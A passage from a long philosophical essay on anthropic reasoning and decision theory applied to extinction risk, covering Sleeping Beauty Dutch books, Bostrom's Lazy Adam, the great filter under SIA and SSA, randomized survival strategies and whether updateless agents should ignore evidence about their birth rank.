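Beauty mistakenly counts her decisions in black rooms only when they help. Seeing a white room rules out the only case where buying a ticket in a black room loses money, which is when Monday's room was black and Tuesday's is grey. Conitzer calculates that, before the experiment, always buying these tickets has an expected loss of 3. An updateless agent would use this figure and refuse to buy them.

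The loss doesn't depend on amnesia. Conitzer also describes two Beauties in separate rooms who share a bank account and reason alike, and they lose money in the same way. Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but Conitzer finds this as unreasonable as watching Kim treat someone on her left kindly and concluding nothing about how she would treat someone on her right.

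Generations deciding whether to fund prevention might also reason alike while knowing they live at different times. A late generation that followed EDT would count the benefits of earlier payments that saved humanity but ignore the histories in which earlier generations paid and humanity died out anyway. The present generation exists in all three situations of the prevention model, so its existence rules none of them out. The figure of 3.0 units for SSA with EDT therefore arises for a different reason than Conitzer's problem does.

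Dutch books now exist against all four combinations of halfer or thirder with CDT or EDT. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) provides the last of the four, using a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty, and argues that the fault lies with CDT because it lets the values of impossible outcomes affect decisions. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* also concludes that CDT doesn't suit the problem. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Dutch books have generally favoured thirders, but a game that Shaw designed in 2013 is supposed to favour halfers under either decision theory.

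Losing money doesn't prove that someone is irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends CDT by pointing out that in one such game, each follower of CDT plays alongside another. With that partner, a player loses $5 by taking part but would face an expected loss of $15 by refusing. This question doesn't arise for an updateless agent that knows in advance which bets it might face, because it won't adopt a policy of accepting them all if refusing them all would do better in every possible case.

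### Plans that seem to change the odds

SSA can also make a plan about future births seem to influence events it cannot affect. In Bostrom's *Lazy Adam*, Adam and Eve are the only people alive and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a one in 10,000 chance of happening.

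If the deer comes, there will only ever be two people, and Adam was certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't, and the total reaches two billion, his chance of being so early was one in a billion. This raises the odds of a deer from about 10,000 to 1 against to about 100,000 to 1 in favour, so Adam can rest and wait for it. In another version, Eve uses the same method to "choose" the top card of a pack that Adam has already shuffled, so the couple seem to change the past.

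Bostrom replies that SSA doesn't give Adam any magical power. Adam has a reason to expect a deer, but he would almost certainly be wrong. An outside observer who knew the same facts about the world would put the chance at one in 10,000. To work out what would have happened had Adam made the resolution, we should imagine a world with the same laws of nature and the same deer in the same places, and in that world no deer limps past. His resolution is at most a sign that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it.

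Adam can't correct himself by adopting our view, because he doesn't know that we will exist. If he knew that, he could work out that no deer was coming. Bostrom compares him to the prisoners in the red cells, who reason well but lose their bets because their situation is unusual.

This reply makes SSA less mysterious, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on SSA. If Adam follows EDT, he still skips the hunt and goes hungry.

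In Bostrom's UN++ plan, a world government faces a series of gamma-ray bursts and resolves to create extra people for each one that occurs. As with the supernova plan, SSA with EDT favours adopting it. Under CDT, the government should not adopt the plan if "causation" excludes strange coincidences of this kind. If a long enough run of them would count as causation, Bostrom finds that the government should adopt the plan if it expects to adopt it, and reject it if it expects to reject it. Its expectation is therefore self-confirming, whereas in the prevention model at a cost of 100 units it is self-undermining.

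Bostrom doesn't think UN++ gives us a reason to believe in such powers now. We have excellent reason to think that nobody will carry out the plan, and someone who accepts SSA should consider the situation astronomically unlikely. He still calls SSA's implications for Adam and Eve deeply counterintuitive and suggests that a modified version of SSA might avoid them, though it might no longer support the Doomsday argument.

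A prevention program looks so poor to someone who combines SSA with EDT because it would lead to a huge number of births. The more people the program would bring into existence, the more surprising it would be to find yourself among the first, so deciding to pay is evidence that something will stop the program from working. In the model, paying raises the agent's probability that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does from 40 percent to 99.6 percent. If Bostrom is right about Adam, the program doesn't cause that doom, just as Adam's resolution doesn't attract the deer.

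### Importance as evidence

Mogensen argues that our apparent ability to prevent extinction is itself a reason for pessimism. We may live in a short period in which humanity can destroy itself but could also make itself safe by spreading to other planets. If so, people alive now are extremely important, meaning that the best or worst thing they could do would make a very large expected difference to the value of human history. Someone who could have prevented extinction but didn't try is still important in this sense.

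Suppose that 10 billion people live during the dangerous period and no one else is as important. They are the most important 10 percent of all people if humanity dies out after 100 billion have lived, but the top 0.01 percent if it lasts until 100 trillion have lived. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to be one of these people in the first case, so the shift is as large as the one from birth rank. Odds of 1 to 19 on extinction become 1000 to 19, as Harris explains in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper.

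Mogensen rejects the original Doomsday argument, but thinks this one survives the usual reply from SIA. On his account, knowing that you are here now already cancels the extra weight SIA gives to a long history. That knowledge also implies that you come before anyone who exists only in the long history, so learning your exact birth rank adds nothing. But it doesn't imply that you are important. When you learn that you are, SSA favours extinction again, and the extra weight from SIA is no longer there to offset this.

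His own numbers don't support this last step. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, your chance of being one of the 10 billion important ones is 10 percent in both histories. Finding out that you are important therefore can't favour either history, even if your earlier evidence left your importance open. Being both early and important is a thousand times as likely in the short history, not a million times, and SIA cancels that factor of a thousand. Someone who accepts SSA without SIA can get the doomsday shift from learning either fact, but learning the other then adds no further shift.

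Mogensen also considers ways to accept the evidence without expecting extinction soon. The danger may never go away, in which case our position is ordinary. But this is little more optimistic, because if the risk stayed at 15 percent a century, humanity would be more than 50 percent likely to die out within 450 years. Alternatively, we may have much less influence than we think, because the effects of our actions get lost in complicated networks and slow institutions. He tentatively favours this second answer, but doesn't know whether it would make preventing extinction a low priority.

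In the prevention model, agents who update on being early would still make the sacrifice. When R is 1000, updating can reduce the probability that the sacrifice saves humanity by a factor of at most 1000, from 0.3 to 0.0003. Survival would still add 999 units, so the expected benefit would be at least about 0.3 units, more than seven times the greatest sacrifice the present generation could make.

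## Whether risks shared by many civilizations deserve extra weight

In the example of 1,000 civilizations, linking their decisions made no difference because the number of civilizations was fixed. But some theories about universal risks imply that many more civilizations face the decision if the risk is real, in which case linking the decisions matters to a total utilitarian. The best-known theory of this kind concerns a late filter, an obstacle that destroys most civilizations after they reach our stage of development.

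### Why SIA favours a late filter

Astronomers have found no sign of a civilization spreading through space. The economist Robin Hanson attributes this to a great filter, which *Two Types of Future Filters* defines as the sum of the obstacles between dead matter and an expanding, visible civilization. We may have already passed the main obstacle, perhaps because life almost never begins, or it may still be ahead of us.

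Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, argues that the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a late filter. Her example has three planets and three stages of life, with our kind of civilization as the middle stage. One planet always reaches the last stage. Three possible worlds, equally likely at first, differ in where the other two planets stop.

| Where the other two planets stop | Inhabited planets at the first, middle and last stage | Total |
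|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| After the first stage | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| After the middle stage | 3, 3, 1 | 7 |

Under SIA, you update on your existence by multiplying the odds by the totals, which gives 3:5:7. Once you learn that you are at the middle stage, only the planets at that stage count, and the odds become 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead has then risen from 1/3 to 3/5. Grace notes that with a realistic number of planets the 3 would be enormous. Turchin gives even prior odds to a universe where we are alone and one where millions of civilizations destroy themselves, and calculates a probability of about 0.999999 for the second.

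This is awkward for anyone who adopted SIA to escape the Doomsday argument. SIA blocks that argument because the same number of people have your birth rank whether history is short or long. But a late filter increases the number of people in your position, so SIA raises the probability that the filter is late.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) also makes the late filter more likely in this example. If each planet has one observer at each stage it reaches, the share of observers at the middle stage is 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 in the three worlds, which gives the late filter a probability of about 45 percent. SIA then raises this to 60 percent. Grace's *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* explains that SIA strengthens SSA's doomsday shift here instead of removing it. Her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), finds that SIA and Neal's full non-indexical conditioning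 reliably imply a greater risk of extinction than people otherwise think, while SSA's results depend on the parameters.

A reply from the same year, *SIA won't doom you*, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If civilizations had only recently begun to appear, even the successful ones might not have reached us yet, and an empty sky would be weak evidence for any filter.

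There is also a good case for a low prior on a late filter. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, find a large probability that there is little or no alien life, even using the optimistic estimates in the literature. Xu and Shulman point out that the paper's estimates of how often life begins span more than 200 orders of magnitude. With that much uncertainty, we don't need a late filter to explain why we see no signs of alien life.

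Xu and Shulman also argue that the possibility of living in a computer simulation undercuts Grace's argument. A civilization that gets past the filter could simulate many people at our stage, and SIA counts them too. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, imagines a 1 percent chance that 1 percent of civilizations each create a billion simulated ones. That makes 100,000 simulated civilizations for every real one, on average. So SIA might favour worlds where some civilizations survive over worlds where they all die. Finnveden notes that this has less effect on what to do, because the real civilizations can have a much larger influence on the future.

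### What a linked agent would pay

Updateless agents don't make Grace's update, but they can act as if they had. Armstrong's 2015 post on the Doomsday argument translates her argument into a decision. An early and a late filter are equally likely. If the filter is early, yours is the only civilization at our stage. If it is late, there are W of them, and each faces a probability p of destruction. Any civilization can pay a cost C to avoid the filter entirely, and its survival is worth B. (The post calls p the chance of getting through the filter, but the calculation needs the chance of being destroyed by it, since payment only helps a civilization that would otherwise have died.)

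A civilization that goes by the prior odds and cares only about itself pays if C is less than Bp/2. A total utilitarian who regards all the civilizations' decisions as linked has to add up what the policy does everywhere. With a late filter, W civilizations pay C and each expects a benefit of Bp. With an early one, a single civilization pays C for nothing. The policy is worth

1/2 × W(Bp − C) − 1/2 × C

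which is positive if

C < BpW / (W + 1)

Suppose B is 1000, p is 0.1 and W is 999. The civilization that cares only about itself would sacrifice up to 50, and the linked total utilitarian would sacrifice up to 99.9. The second agent puts the probability of a late filter at 1/2, and so gives its own civilization a 5 percent chance of destruction, although its choice makes it seem to put the probability of a late filter at 0.999.

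The difference is larger if a late filter starts out unlikely. With a prior probability of q, the two limits are

qBp and Bp × qW / (qW + 1 − q)

If q is 1 percent, the first limit is 1 and the second is about 91.

Armstrong attributes the difference to total utilitarian values. In the comments, he adds a version with bets, in which a correct bet on a late filter has many more winners than a correct bet on an early one. With even prior odds and W at 999, a linked total utilitarian should accept odds of up to 999 to 1, much as the presumptuous philosopher would. An average utilitarian who counts everyone in all the civilizations doesn't have this reason to favour the late filter. If the benefit is a fixed sum of welfare that doesn't change how many people exist, dividing it by the population removes W from the calculation and returns the limit to 50.

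The extra weight comes from the number of deciders, not from the risk being universal. If 999 civilizations exist at our stage whether the filter is early or late, they all pay in both cases, and the total utilitarian's limit is again 50. A risk found only on certain planets would also get extra weight if it implied more deciders. For instance, if volcanic planets were much more likely to produce civilizations, a theory on which such planets were common would imply more civilizations like ours, each facing its own volcanic risk.

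This gives Turchin a better argument than the one that starts from our birth rank. In the earlier choice between two hazards, an updateless total utilitarian preferred to prevent the local one, by 49 units to 9.5, but that assumed the same number of civilizations whether or not the universal hazard was real. Suppose instead that there are 999 civilizations at our stage if the universal hazard is real and only one if it isn't. Protection against the universal hazard is then worth 999 × 9.5, or about 9,500 units. Protection against the local hazard is still worth 49, because it is wasted in the universe with 999 civilizations. The updateless total utilitarian now prefers to prevent the universal hazard, and would do so whenever that hazard implies more than about five times as many civilizations.

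Those civilizations also have to reason like us. If only about a tenth of the 999 do, W falls to 100. This barely matters with even prior odds, since the limit is still 99, but with a 1 percent prior the limit drops from 91 to 50.

### Counting the same civilizations twice

A follower of SIA who uses causal decision theory (CDT) reaches the same limits as the linked agent. SIA multiplies the odds of a late filter by W, and CDT then counts only the effects of one civilization's payment.

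A total utilitarian who combines SIA with evidential decision theory (EDT) counts W twice. SIA makes the late filter W times more likely, and the agent also treats its decision as evidence that W civilizations will pay and benefit. The multiplier is W², which is almost a million when W is 999. The table gives the most that each agent will pay for this value of W when B is 1000 and p is 0.1.

| Procedure | Even prior odds | Prior of 1 percent | Prior of one in a million |
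|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, caring only about one's own civilization | 50 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| UDT with linked decisions, or SIA with CDT | 99.9 | 91 | 0.1 |
| SIA with EDT | 99.9999 | 99.99 | 50 |

The mistake is harmless at even odds, because neither agent will pay more than Bp, which is 100. With a prior of one in a million, the mistake raises the payment limit by a factor of 500.

Combining SIA with EDT can also lead to bad bets. Suppose early and late filters are equally likely a priori, and each civilization can take a bet that wins £1 if the filter is late but loses £10,000 if it is early. If the filter is late, 999 civilizations win £1 each, and if it is early, one civilization loses £10,000, so a policy of accepting loses about £4,500 on average. An agent who combines SIA with EDT expects to gain 0.999 × 999 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about £988, and so accepts. Briggs's thirder who follows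 EDT makes the same mistake.

SIA with CDT doesn't always match linked decisions, because the two methods can count different people. A comment on Finnveden's post compares a theory on which life is certain on Earth and absent elsewhere with a theory on which every planet has a 50 percent chance of life. SIA favours the first by two to one, because it makes our existence twice as likely. An agent using Armstrong's anthropic decision theory counts everyone who reasons like us, including those who evolved in other circumstances. If there are 1,000 planets and life always leads to such reasoners, the agent gives the second theory 500 times as much weight as the first.

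### What the empty sky allows

Turchin and Yampolskiy argue in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that a late filter can explain an empty sky only if it stops every civilization, whatever its biology or politics, since one survivor could colonize everything we can see. They exclude hostile artificial intelligence because it could itself spread through space. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) presents asteroids and supervolcanoes as poor candidates too, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to avoid them. So not all of Turchin's universal risks qualify as late filters.

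Armstrong's formula lets you choose p and W separately, but the fact that we see no other civilizations limits W for a given p. If a hazard destroys 90 percent of civilizations, there can't have been many more than ten in our region, or we would probably see a survivor. If it destroys 99.9 percent, there could have been about a thousand. With p at 0.1, as in the example above, nine civilizations in ten survive, so the hazard doesn't explain why we see no others, and W can be only about 1.1. The linked agent's limit then falls from 99.9 to about 53. W could be larger if the other civilizations are too distant or too recent to have reached us.

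Finnveden has a more general reason to doubt the extra weight. If one universe has a single civilization with an even chance of spreading through space, and another has 1,000 civilizations with a 1 in 2,000 chance each, an average of half a civilization succeeds in each universe. A program that multiplies every civilization's chance of success by 1.1 adds an average of 0.05 successful civilizations in both universes, because the larger number of deciders offsets the smaller effect of each decision. A total utilitarian who cares mainly about the long-term future should then go by the ordinary probabilities, without extra weight for a late filter. Armstrong gets a different answer because his civilizations can remove the danger entirely. Finnveden adds that someone who values only people and animals already alive would still have more influence in the universe with more deciders.

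It may be hard to find a program that removes the danger. Shulman (2012), in *Future Filter Fatalism*, compares us to the man in an old story who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to find him. If almost every civilization like ours fails, the strategies such civilizations adopt almost never work, so adopting one is strong evidence that it won't work. Shulman thinks we could expect success only if we were very confident that our strategy was both good and highly unusual, and knowing about the filter is not unusual enough.

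An updateless agent reaches a similar conclusion without treating its choice as evidence. Suppose a program works either everywhere or nowhere, with even odds, and that the filter destroys everyone it doesn't protect. Up to 999 civilizations could appear in the same region, one after another. If the program works, the first one pays, survives and fills the region, so no others have to pay. If it doesn't work, all 999 pay for nothing. The policy is worth

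1/2 × (B − C) − 1/2 × 999C

which is positive only if C is less than B/1000. With B at 1000, the limit is 1, whereas a civilization that considered only itself would pay up to 500. The many deciders now count against paying, because most of them exist only if the program fails. SIA with CDT gives the same limit, since SIA lowers the chance that the program works from 1/2 to 1/1000.

Even a limit of 1 justifies prevention. B is nearly the same here as the 999 units that survival adds in the prevention model, where the present generation could sacrifice at most 0.04. The larger effect is on which program to choose. Turchin and Yampolskiy quote a 2017 paper by Miller and Felton, who think the cheapest and most promising strategies are the ones other civilizations are most likely to have tried. They recommend looking for knowledge that earlier civilizations could not have had, because the universe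 has changed since then.

### Random strategies

If Death can predict where you will go, you can toss a coin to choose between Damascus and Aleppo, which gives you an even chance of survival. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that humanity could respond to a late filter in a similar way, for example by choosing at random which technologies to give up. In a 2018 draft, Turchin calls this the opposite of preventing universal risks.

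They don't expect a random strategy to work often. If 100 earlier civilizations all died, a random strategy that saved one in ten would have left about ten survivors for us to see. They therefore put the chance of success at 1 percent at best, which corresponds to about seven random choices between two options. They also recognize that the strategy could itself be the filter, if every civilization gave up its best plan and died as a result. To address this, they propose first tossing a coin to decide whether to randomize at all.

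Whether this is a good idea depends on what you value. Suppose 1,000 civilizations must each choose between two methods of prevention, and only one works, the same one everywhere. The first method has a 60 percent chance of being the one that works, and the second has a 40 percent chance.

If every civilization takes the first method, 600 survive on average, but there is a 40 percent chance that none do. If each tosses a fair coin, 500 survive on average, but some almost certainly will. A total utilitarian who values each surviving civilization equally should want them all to take the first method. A civilization that cares only about itself should also prefer the first method, since tossing a coin lowers its own chance of survival from 60 to 50 percent. Someone who mainly wants intelligent life to continue somewhere should prefer the coin.

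This insurance doesn't require giving up 100 civilizations, however. If each civilization has only a 1 percent chance of taking the second method, 598 survive on average, and the chance that none do falls to less than 1 in 50,000. With Turchin and Yampolskiy's preliminary coin toss, about 750 would take the first method and 250 the second, and 550 would survive on average. It makes sense for a larger share to take the second method if each additional survivor is worth less than the one before. For example, if value grows with the square root of the number of survivors, about 31 percent of civilizations should take the second method.

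Because the same method is right for every civilization, a single mistaken policy can kill them all. If the right method varied independently from one civilization to the next, all of them could choose the first method and about 600 would survive. Total failure would be so unlikely that they would have no need to insure against it.

An updateless agent doesn't need a coin, because a policy can assign different actions to different observations. It could tell civilizations with an odd number of planets in their system to try one method and those with an even number to try another. Turchin and Yampolskiy mention a more useful signal, the age of the universe. They take up a suggestion from Vladimir Slepnev, who imagines a student guessing which fruit an examiner has in mind after an equally clever student has failed. The second student should avoid the obvious answer. But civilizations don't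 know how many others came before them, so if they all assumed that 100 had, they would all try the same unusual strategy and fail. The age of the universe would help them choose different strategies.

The same reasoning can change which method looks better. Suppose there is an even chance that an earlier civilization near us tried the first method, and that we would see it if it had survived. Seeing no such civilization then lowers the probability that the first method works from 60 percent to 43 percent. A civilization that updates on this should switch to the second method, even if it has no interest in randomizing.

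### Competition for space

Survival adds less to the universe if other civilizations would have filled the same space anyway, and Finnveden estimates how much less. SIA, or linked decisions combined with total utilitarian values, favours theories on which civilizations are common. But we see no other civilizations, which limits how common they can be, because if there were too many, at least one would probably have reached us. Finnveden combines both considerations in a simulation of civilizations spreading at 80 percent of the speed of light, leaving aside theories on which almost no civilization can spread through space.

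On average, others already occupy 95 percent of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth could get there. Of the 5 percent that Earth reaches first, other civilizations would eventually have taken 64 percent, and the remaining 36 percent would have stayed empty. The 64 percent figure ranges from about 50 to 80 percent under different assumptions about when planets form and how long civilizations take to develop. The choice of anthropic theory also matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares three approaches that earlier studies had used separately: SIA (Olson and Ord), SSA (Hanson and colleagues) and Finnveden's focus on decisions.

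In the prevention model, paying was worth 299.7 units to an updateless total utilitarian. If all the additional lives would occupy space of this kind, and other civilizations are as valuable as ours, paying is worth 36 percent as much, or about 108 units. If the others are half as valuable, the figure is about 204. If they do as much harm as we do good, keeping them out adds to the benefit and raises the figure to about 490. But the lives in the model's long history may not require any of this space. Ten billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, would bring the total to 200 trillion in two million years without leaving Earth, and competition for distant galaxies would not reduce that number.

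Finnveden thinks that competition gives some reason to shift effort from preventing extinction to improving the future, provided that other civilizations are a good thing. If we make better use of the space we get, the whole improvement counts, whoever would have had that space otherwise. In another post, Shulman considers two neighbouring civilizations, one that wants to create happy lives and one that only wants to expand. He thinks the first could expand almost as fast as the second if it claimed its territory before using it to create happy lives. If the two divided the universe evenly, the result could still be half as good as if the first had it all.

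When civilizations compete for the same region, linking their decisions can lower the amount each should pay to prevent extinction. Suppose either of two civilizations could fill a region worth 1000 units, whoever fills it. Each has a 50 percent chance of survival without a prevention program and is certain to survive with one. If neither pays, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one survives and fills the region. A civilization that takes the other's 50 percent chance as given can raise this to 100 percent, so it should pay up to 250 units. But if both pay, they spend twice as much for the same 25 percentage points, so a total utilitarian whose decision is linked to the other civilization's should pay no more than 125.

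## Whether to set aside evidence about one's own position

The updateless answers so far depend on the premise that people should decide how much to spend on prevention without revising their probabilities in light of their own place in history. Someone who rejects this premise, accepts the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and follows evidential decision theory (EDT) values the program in the prevention model at about 3 units instead of 299.7. The main argument for the premise is that an agent who could choose in advance how to make decisions would choose to be updateless. This argument works better for coin tosses than for birth ranks, because nobody could have made that choice before having a birth rank.

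### What an agent would choose beforehand

In counterfactual mugging, people who would pay Omega $100 on heads receive $10,000 on tails. Before the toss, making sure that you will pay is therefore worth up to $4,950 to you, but once you have seen heads and updated on it, you will refuse. So if you expect to meet Omega and can change how you make decisions, you should stop yourself from updating on how the coin lands.

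Agents who update on their position can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) describes the bets that Briggs devised against a thirder who follows EDT. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on heads and loses slightly less than $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses slightly less than $20 on heads and wins slightly more than $5 on tails. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts two wins of $5 on tails, so she expects a small profit and accepts. But she loses about $5 overall whichever way the coin lands. If she had chosen a policy on Sunday, she would have taken only the first bet.

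Beauty loses because she counts the second waking twice, and the same double counting can happen with ordinary evidence. DiGiovanni discusses an example from Paul Christiano, in which you are 50 percent confident in a mathematical statement until a calculator with a 1 percent error rate indicates that it is true. Christiano thinks it is clear that you should then bet as if you were 99 percent confident.

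Now suppose 100 people who reason alike each have such a calculator, and 99 of the calculators are right. Someone who follows EDT and cares about everyone's winnings sees "true" and updates to odds of 99 to 1 that the statement is true. They then expect 99 winners if it is true and only one loser if it is false, so they will bet at odds of 9,801 to 1. An updateless agent counts the 99 winners only once and bets at 99 to 1.

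Choosing a policy in advance also helps with coordination. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies agents who forget what they have already done. It compares the best policy chosen at the outset with equilibria, in which the agent has no reason to change its choice in one situation if its choices in the others stay the same. One kind of equilibrium applies to thirders who follow causal decision theory (CDT), and another to followers of EDT who still assign heads a probability of 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.

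Either agent could get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Suppose humanity is a single agent that decides for two successive generations, and a prevention program works only if both generations pay for it. If each generation expects the other to refuse, neither has a reason to pay, even though the program would be worth far more than it costs. An agent that chose a single policy for both generations would have both pay.

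### People who never had the choice

A disposition can be worth having even if acting on it would sometimes be irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviews the standard view that it can be better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. If she does, paying her will hurt him less than refusing and exposing both his indiscretion and her blackmail. But if she knew that he would refuse, she would leave him alone. Donald would therefore benefit from being someone who refuses, though on the standard view this doesn't make it rational to refuse once she has blackmailed him. Similarly, the benefits of being updateless don't show that an agent who isn't updateless should act as if it were.

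DiGiovanni makes a similar point about evidence from one's position. A follower of EDT who can commit to a policy on Sunday will do so, because committing is an available action and avoids the certain loss. If Beauty could not commit beforehand, she wakes up believing that tails is more likely, and by her own beliefs the second bet is worth taking whether or not she took the first. DiGiovanni compares this to the claim that you should pay Omega if you had a chance to commit, but not if you were "born into" the problem.

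You can also have a reason to follow a plan you never committed to. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* derives the usual updateless advice from something like cooperating with your past self. Beauty could refuse the second bet because her Sunday self would have wanted her to.

But nobody has a past self who lacked a birth rank. Even the first humans knew they were not born after the first 200 billion people. If they had accepted SSA and thought about binding their descendants to a policy, they would already have made the doomsday shift. The same goes for anyone who becomes updateless today. DiGiovanni thinks such a person should start from the probabilities they have at the time, including anything they have inferred from their position. In the prevention model, someone who accepts SSA, follows EDT and then becomes updateless would still value the program at about 3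 units.

Justifying the figure of 299.7 to this person requires Armstrong's principle that it doesn't matter how agents got into their situation. He motivates it by imagining that Beauty forgets everything that happened before Monday. Someone then offers to restore these memories, for a price, while she decides about the coupon. Armstrong thinks she shouldn't pay, because nothing she could remember would affect her decision.

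This is convincing for Beauty, who existed on Sunday, but less so for people who could only have made an unbiased choice before they existed. Armstrong himself is unsure how far this reasoning extends. In a note on selfish agents, he doubts that a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing who they will be, can also hide whether they exist.

### Worlds that are known not to exist

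Paying Omega also seems to require caring about a world you know isn't real. DiGiovanni says that once the coin has landed heads, the world where it landed tails "simply doesn't exist", and he sees no reason to keep giving it equal weight. *Another attempt to explain UDT* defends paying on the grounds that your decision affects both worlds and that, by assumption, both have equal weight. This argument is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who has stopped caring about the tails world.

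The objection is much weaker against the updateless view of extinction. In the prevention model, the present generation has the same birth rank in all three situations, so nobody has to sacrifice anything for a world they know isn't real. The dispute with SSA is about how much weight to give each world that might be real. You could therefore refuse to give Omega $100 and still value the prevention program at 299.7 units.

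One way to do this is to accept SSA with what DiGiovanni calls a minimal reference class. You rule out any world in which nobody has your evidence, and otherwise leave the probabilities unchanged. DiGiovanni explains how this differs from the usual assumptions by separating how likely you were to exist in a given world from how likely you were, if you did exist there, to be any particular observer.

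| How likely you were to exist | Who you could have been | Resulting view | Doomsday shift from birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, if the world allowed it | Anyone | SSA with a wide reference class | Yes |
| More likely in worlds with more people | Anyone | SIA | No, because the effects cancel |
| Certain, if the world allowed it | Only the person you are | SSA with a minimal reference class | No |

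On the third view, you were always going to be born early, so your birth rank is no more surprising in a long history than in a short one. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this view but thinks the other two are also defensible.

DiGiovanni objects to choosing among them by which ones lose bets. Those losses occur only if you follow EDT and care about other people in your position. If you used the losses to decide what to believe, how much you updated would depend on how confident you were in EDT and how selfish you were, which he finds bizarrely ad hoc. A commenter agrees, but takes this as a sign of some deeper mistake, not as a point in favour of updating.

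The objection works against someone who adopts a belief to make certain bets come out well. It is weaker against updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the same actions whichever view of the evidence is correct. A follower of UDT could accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA) as an account of what to believe and still not act on it. But they would have to explain why they should act on beliefs they don't hold, and the argument from advance choice doesn't help much to explain this for birth ranks.

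### How far back to go

Someone who sets aside evidence about their position also has to decide which earlier probabilities to return to. In the discussion of DiGiovanni's post, a commenter imagines becoming updateless later but going back to the probabilities held today. By then, you might think that you would have made the same resolution at 15 if you had known about updatelessness, and that not knowing was just a historical accident. The commenter asks why you wouldn't then go back to the probabilities you had at 15. DiGiovanni replies that he sees no mistake to correct from his present perspective. Another commenter asks whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have that kind of power over them.

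In Dai's version of UDT, the input includes all of your memories, so the prior isn't updated on anything you know. The table shows what happens in the prevention model if a total utilitarian first updates on some of this information and then chooses the policy that would be the best news.

| Information already counted | Chance of a long history if the present generation pays | Chance if it doesn't | Value of paying, before its cost |
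|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 299.7 |
| Existence, under SIA | 99.98% | 99.90% | 0.75 |
| Existence and birth rank, under SIA | 80% | 50% | 299.7 |
| Existence and birth rank, under SSA | 0.40% | 0.10% | 3.0 |

The second row is the strangest. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence multiplies the weight of every long history by 1000. If you then ignore your birth rank, nothing brings the weight back down. You are almost certain that humanity will last whatever the present generation does, so paying adds only 0.75 units. Ignoring your birth rank therefore makes sense under SIA only if you also ignore the fact that you exist. (All of these figures are still well above 0.04 units, the most that the present generation could sacrifice.)

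With a late filter, the starting point can determine whether a civilization should pay at all. In the earlier example, there are 999 civilizations, survival is worth 1000, and a late filter, which has a prior probability of one in a million, destroys a tenth of them. A total utilitarian who links the civilizations' decisions and starts from the prior will pay up to 0.1. One who first updates on existing under SIA and then chooses a policy for all the civilizations will pay up to 50. The two disagree about any program that costs between 0.1 and 50, although they have the same values and know the same facts.

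Ordinary evidence doesn't cause this problem, because the answer is the same however far back you go. Suppose that, before anyone looked at the sky, there was a 1/2 chance that it would be full of visible civilizations, a 1/4 chance of an early filter and a 1/4 chance of a late one. The policy "pay if the sky is empty" does nothing in the universe where the sky is full. The other two possibilities are equally likely, so the limit is 99.9, the same as for an agent who looked at the sky first and started from even odds.

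Setting aside your knowledge of the laws of physics matters only if outcomes in worlds with different laws depend on your decision. An invented case combines the late filter with counterfactual mugging. In this case, a late filter was as likely as an early one until physicists proved that the laws of nature rule out a late one. Under the other possible laws, a predictor would have protected all 999 civilizations, but only if it foresaw that a lone civilization like ours would pay.

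An agent whose prior does not assume the known laws of physics weighs what it would lose against a benefit of 999 × 100, or 99,900. It would give up even its own survival, which is worth only 1000. An agent who takes the known laws for granted would give up nothing. There is no evidence that such a predictor exists, but the example shows how much an updateless agent might sacrifice for worlds that science has already ruled out.

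People also can't look up the probabilities they would have had before they existed. The figures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the prevention model represent estimates by people who already know when they live. If Dieks is right that ordinary estimates of the danger already reflect this knowledge, an updateless agent would have to work out how to remove its effect from them, which is harder than declining to update a second time.

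### Who reasons alike

An agent who sets aside evidence about its position usually relies on linked decisions to make up for it. DiGiovanni gives an example of what can go wrong if the links are weak. Ten people close their eyes while God chooses one of them at random and tosses a coin. God puts a red jacket on only the chosen person if the coin lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Anyone who finds themselves in a red jacket can take a bet, which in this version wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails.

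Before the toss, each person has a 1/20 chance of winning $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing $1, so a policy of accepting loses 25 cents on average. Suppose you are wearing a jacket and don't treat this as evidence, because somebody was going to get one either way. If you count what all ten people would lose on tails, you refuse. But if you think the others might decide differently, or you don't care about their money, you expect to gain 1/2 × $5 − 1/2 × $1, or $2, and you accept. Someone who treats the jacket as evidence gives tails a probability of 10/11 and refuses without having to consider the others.

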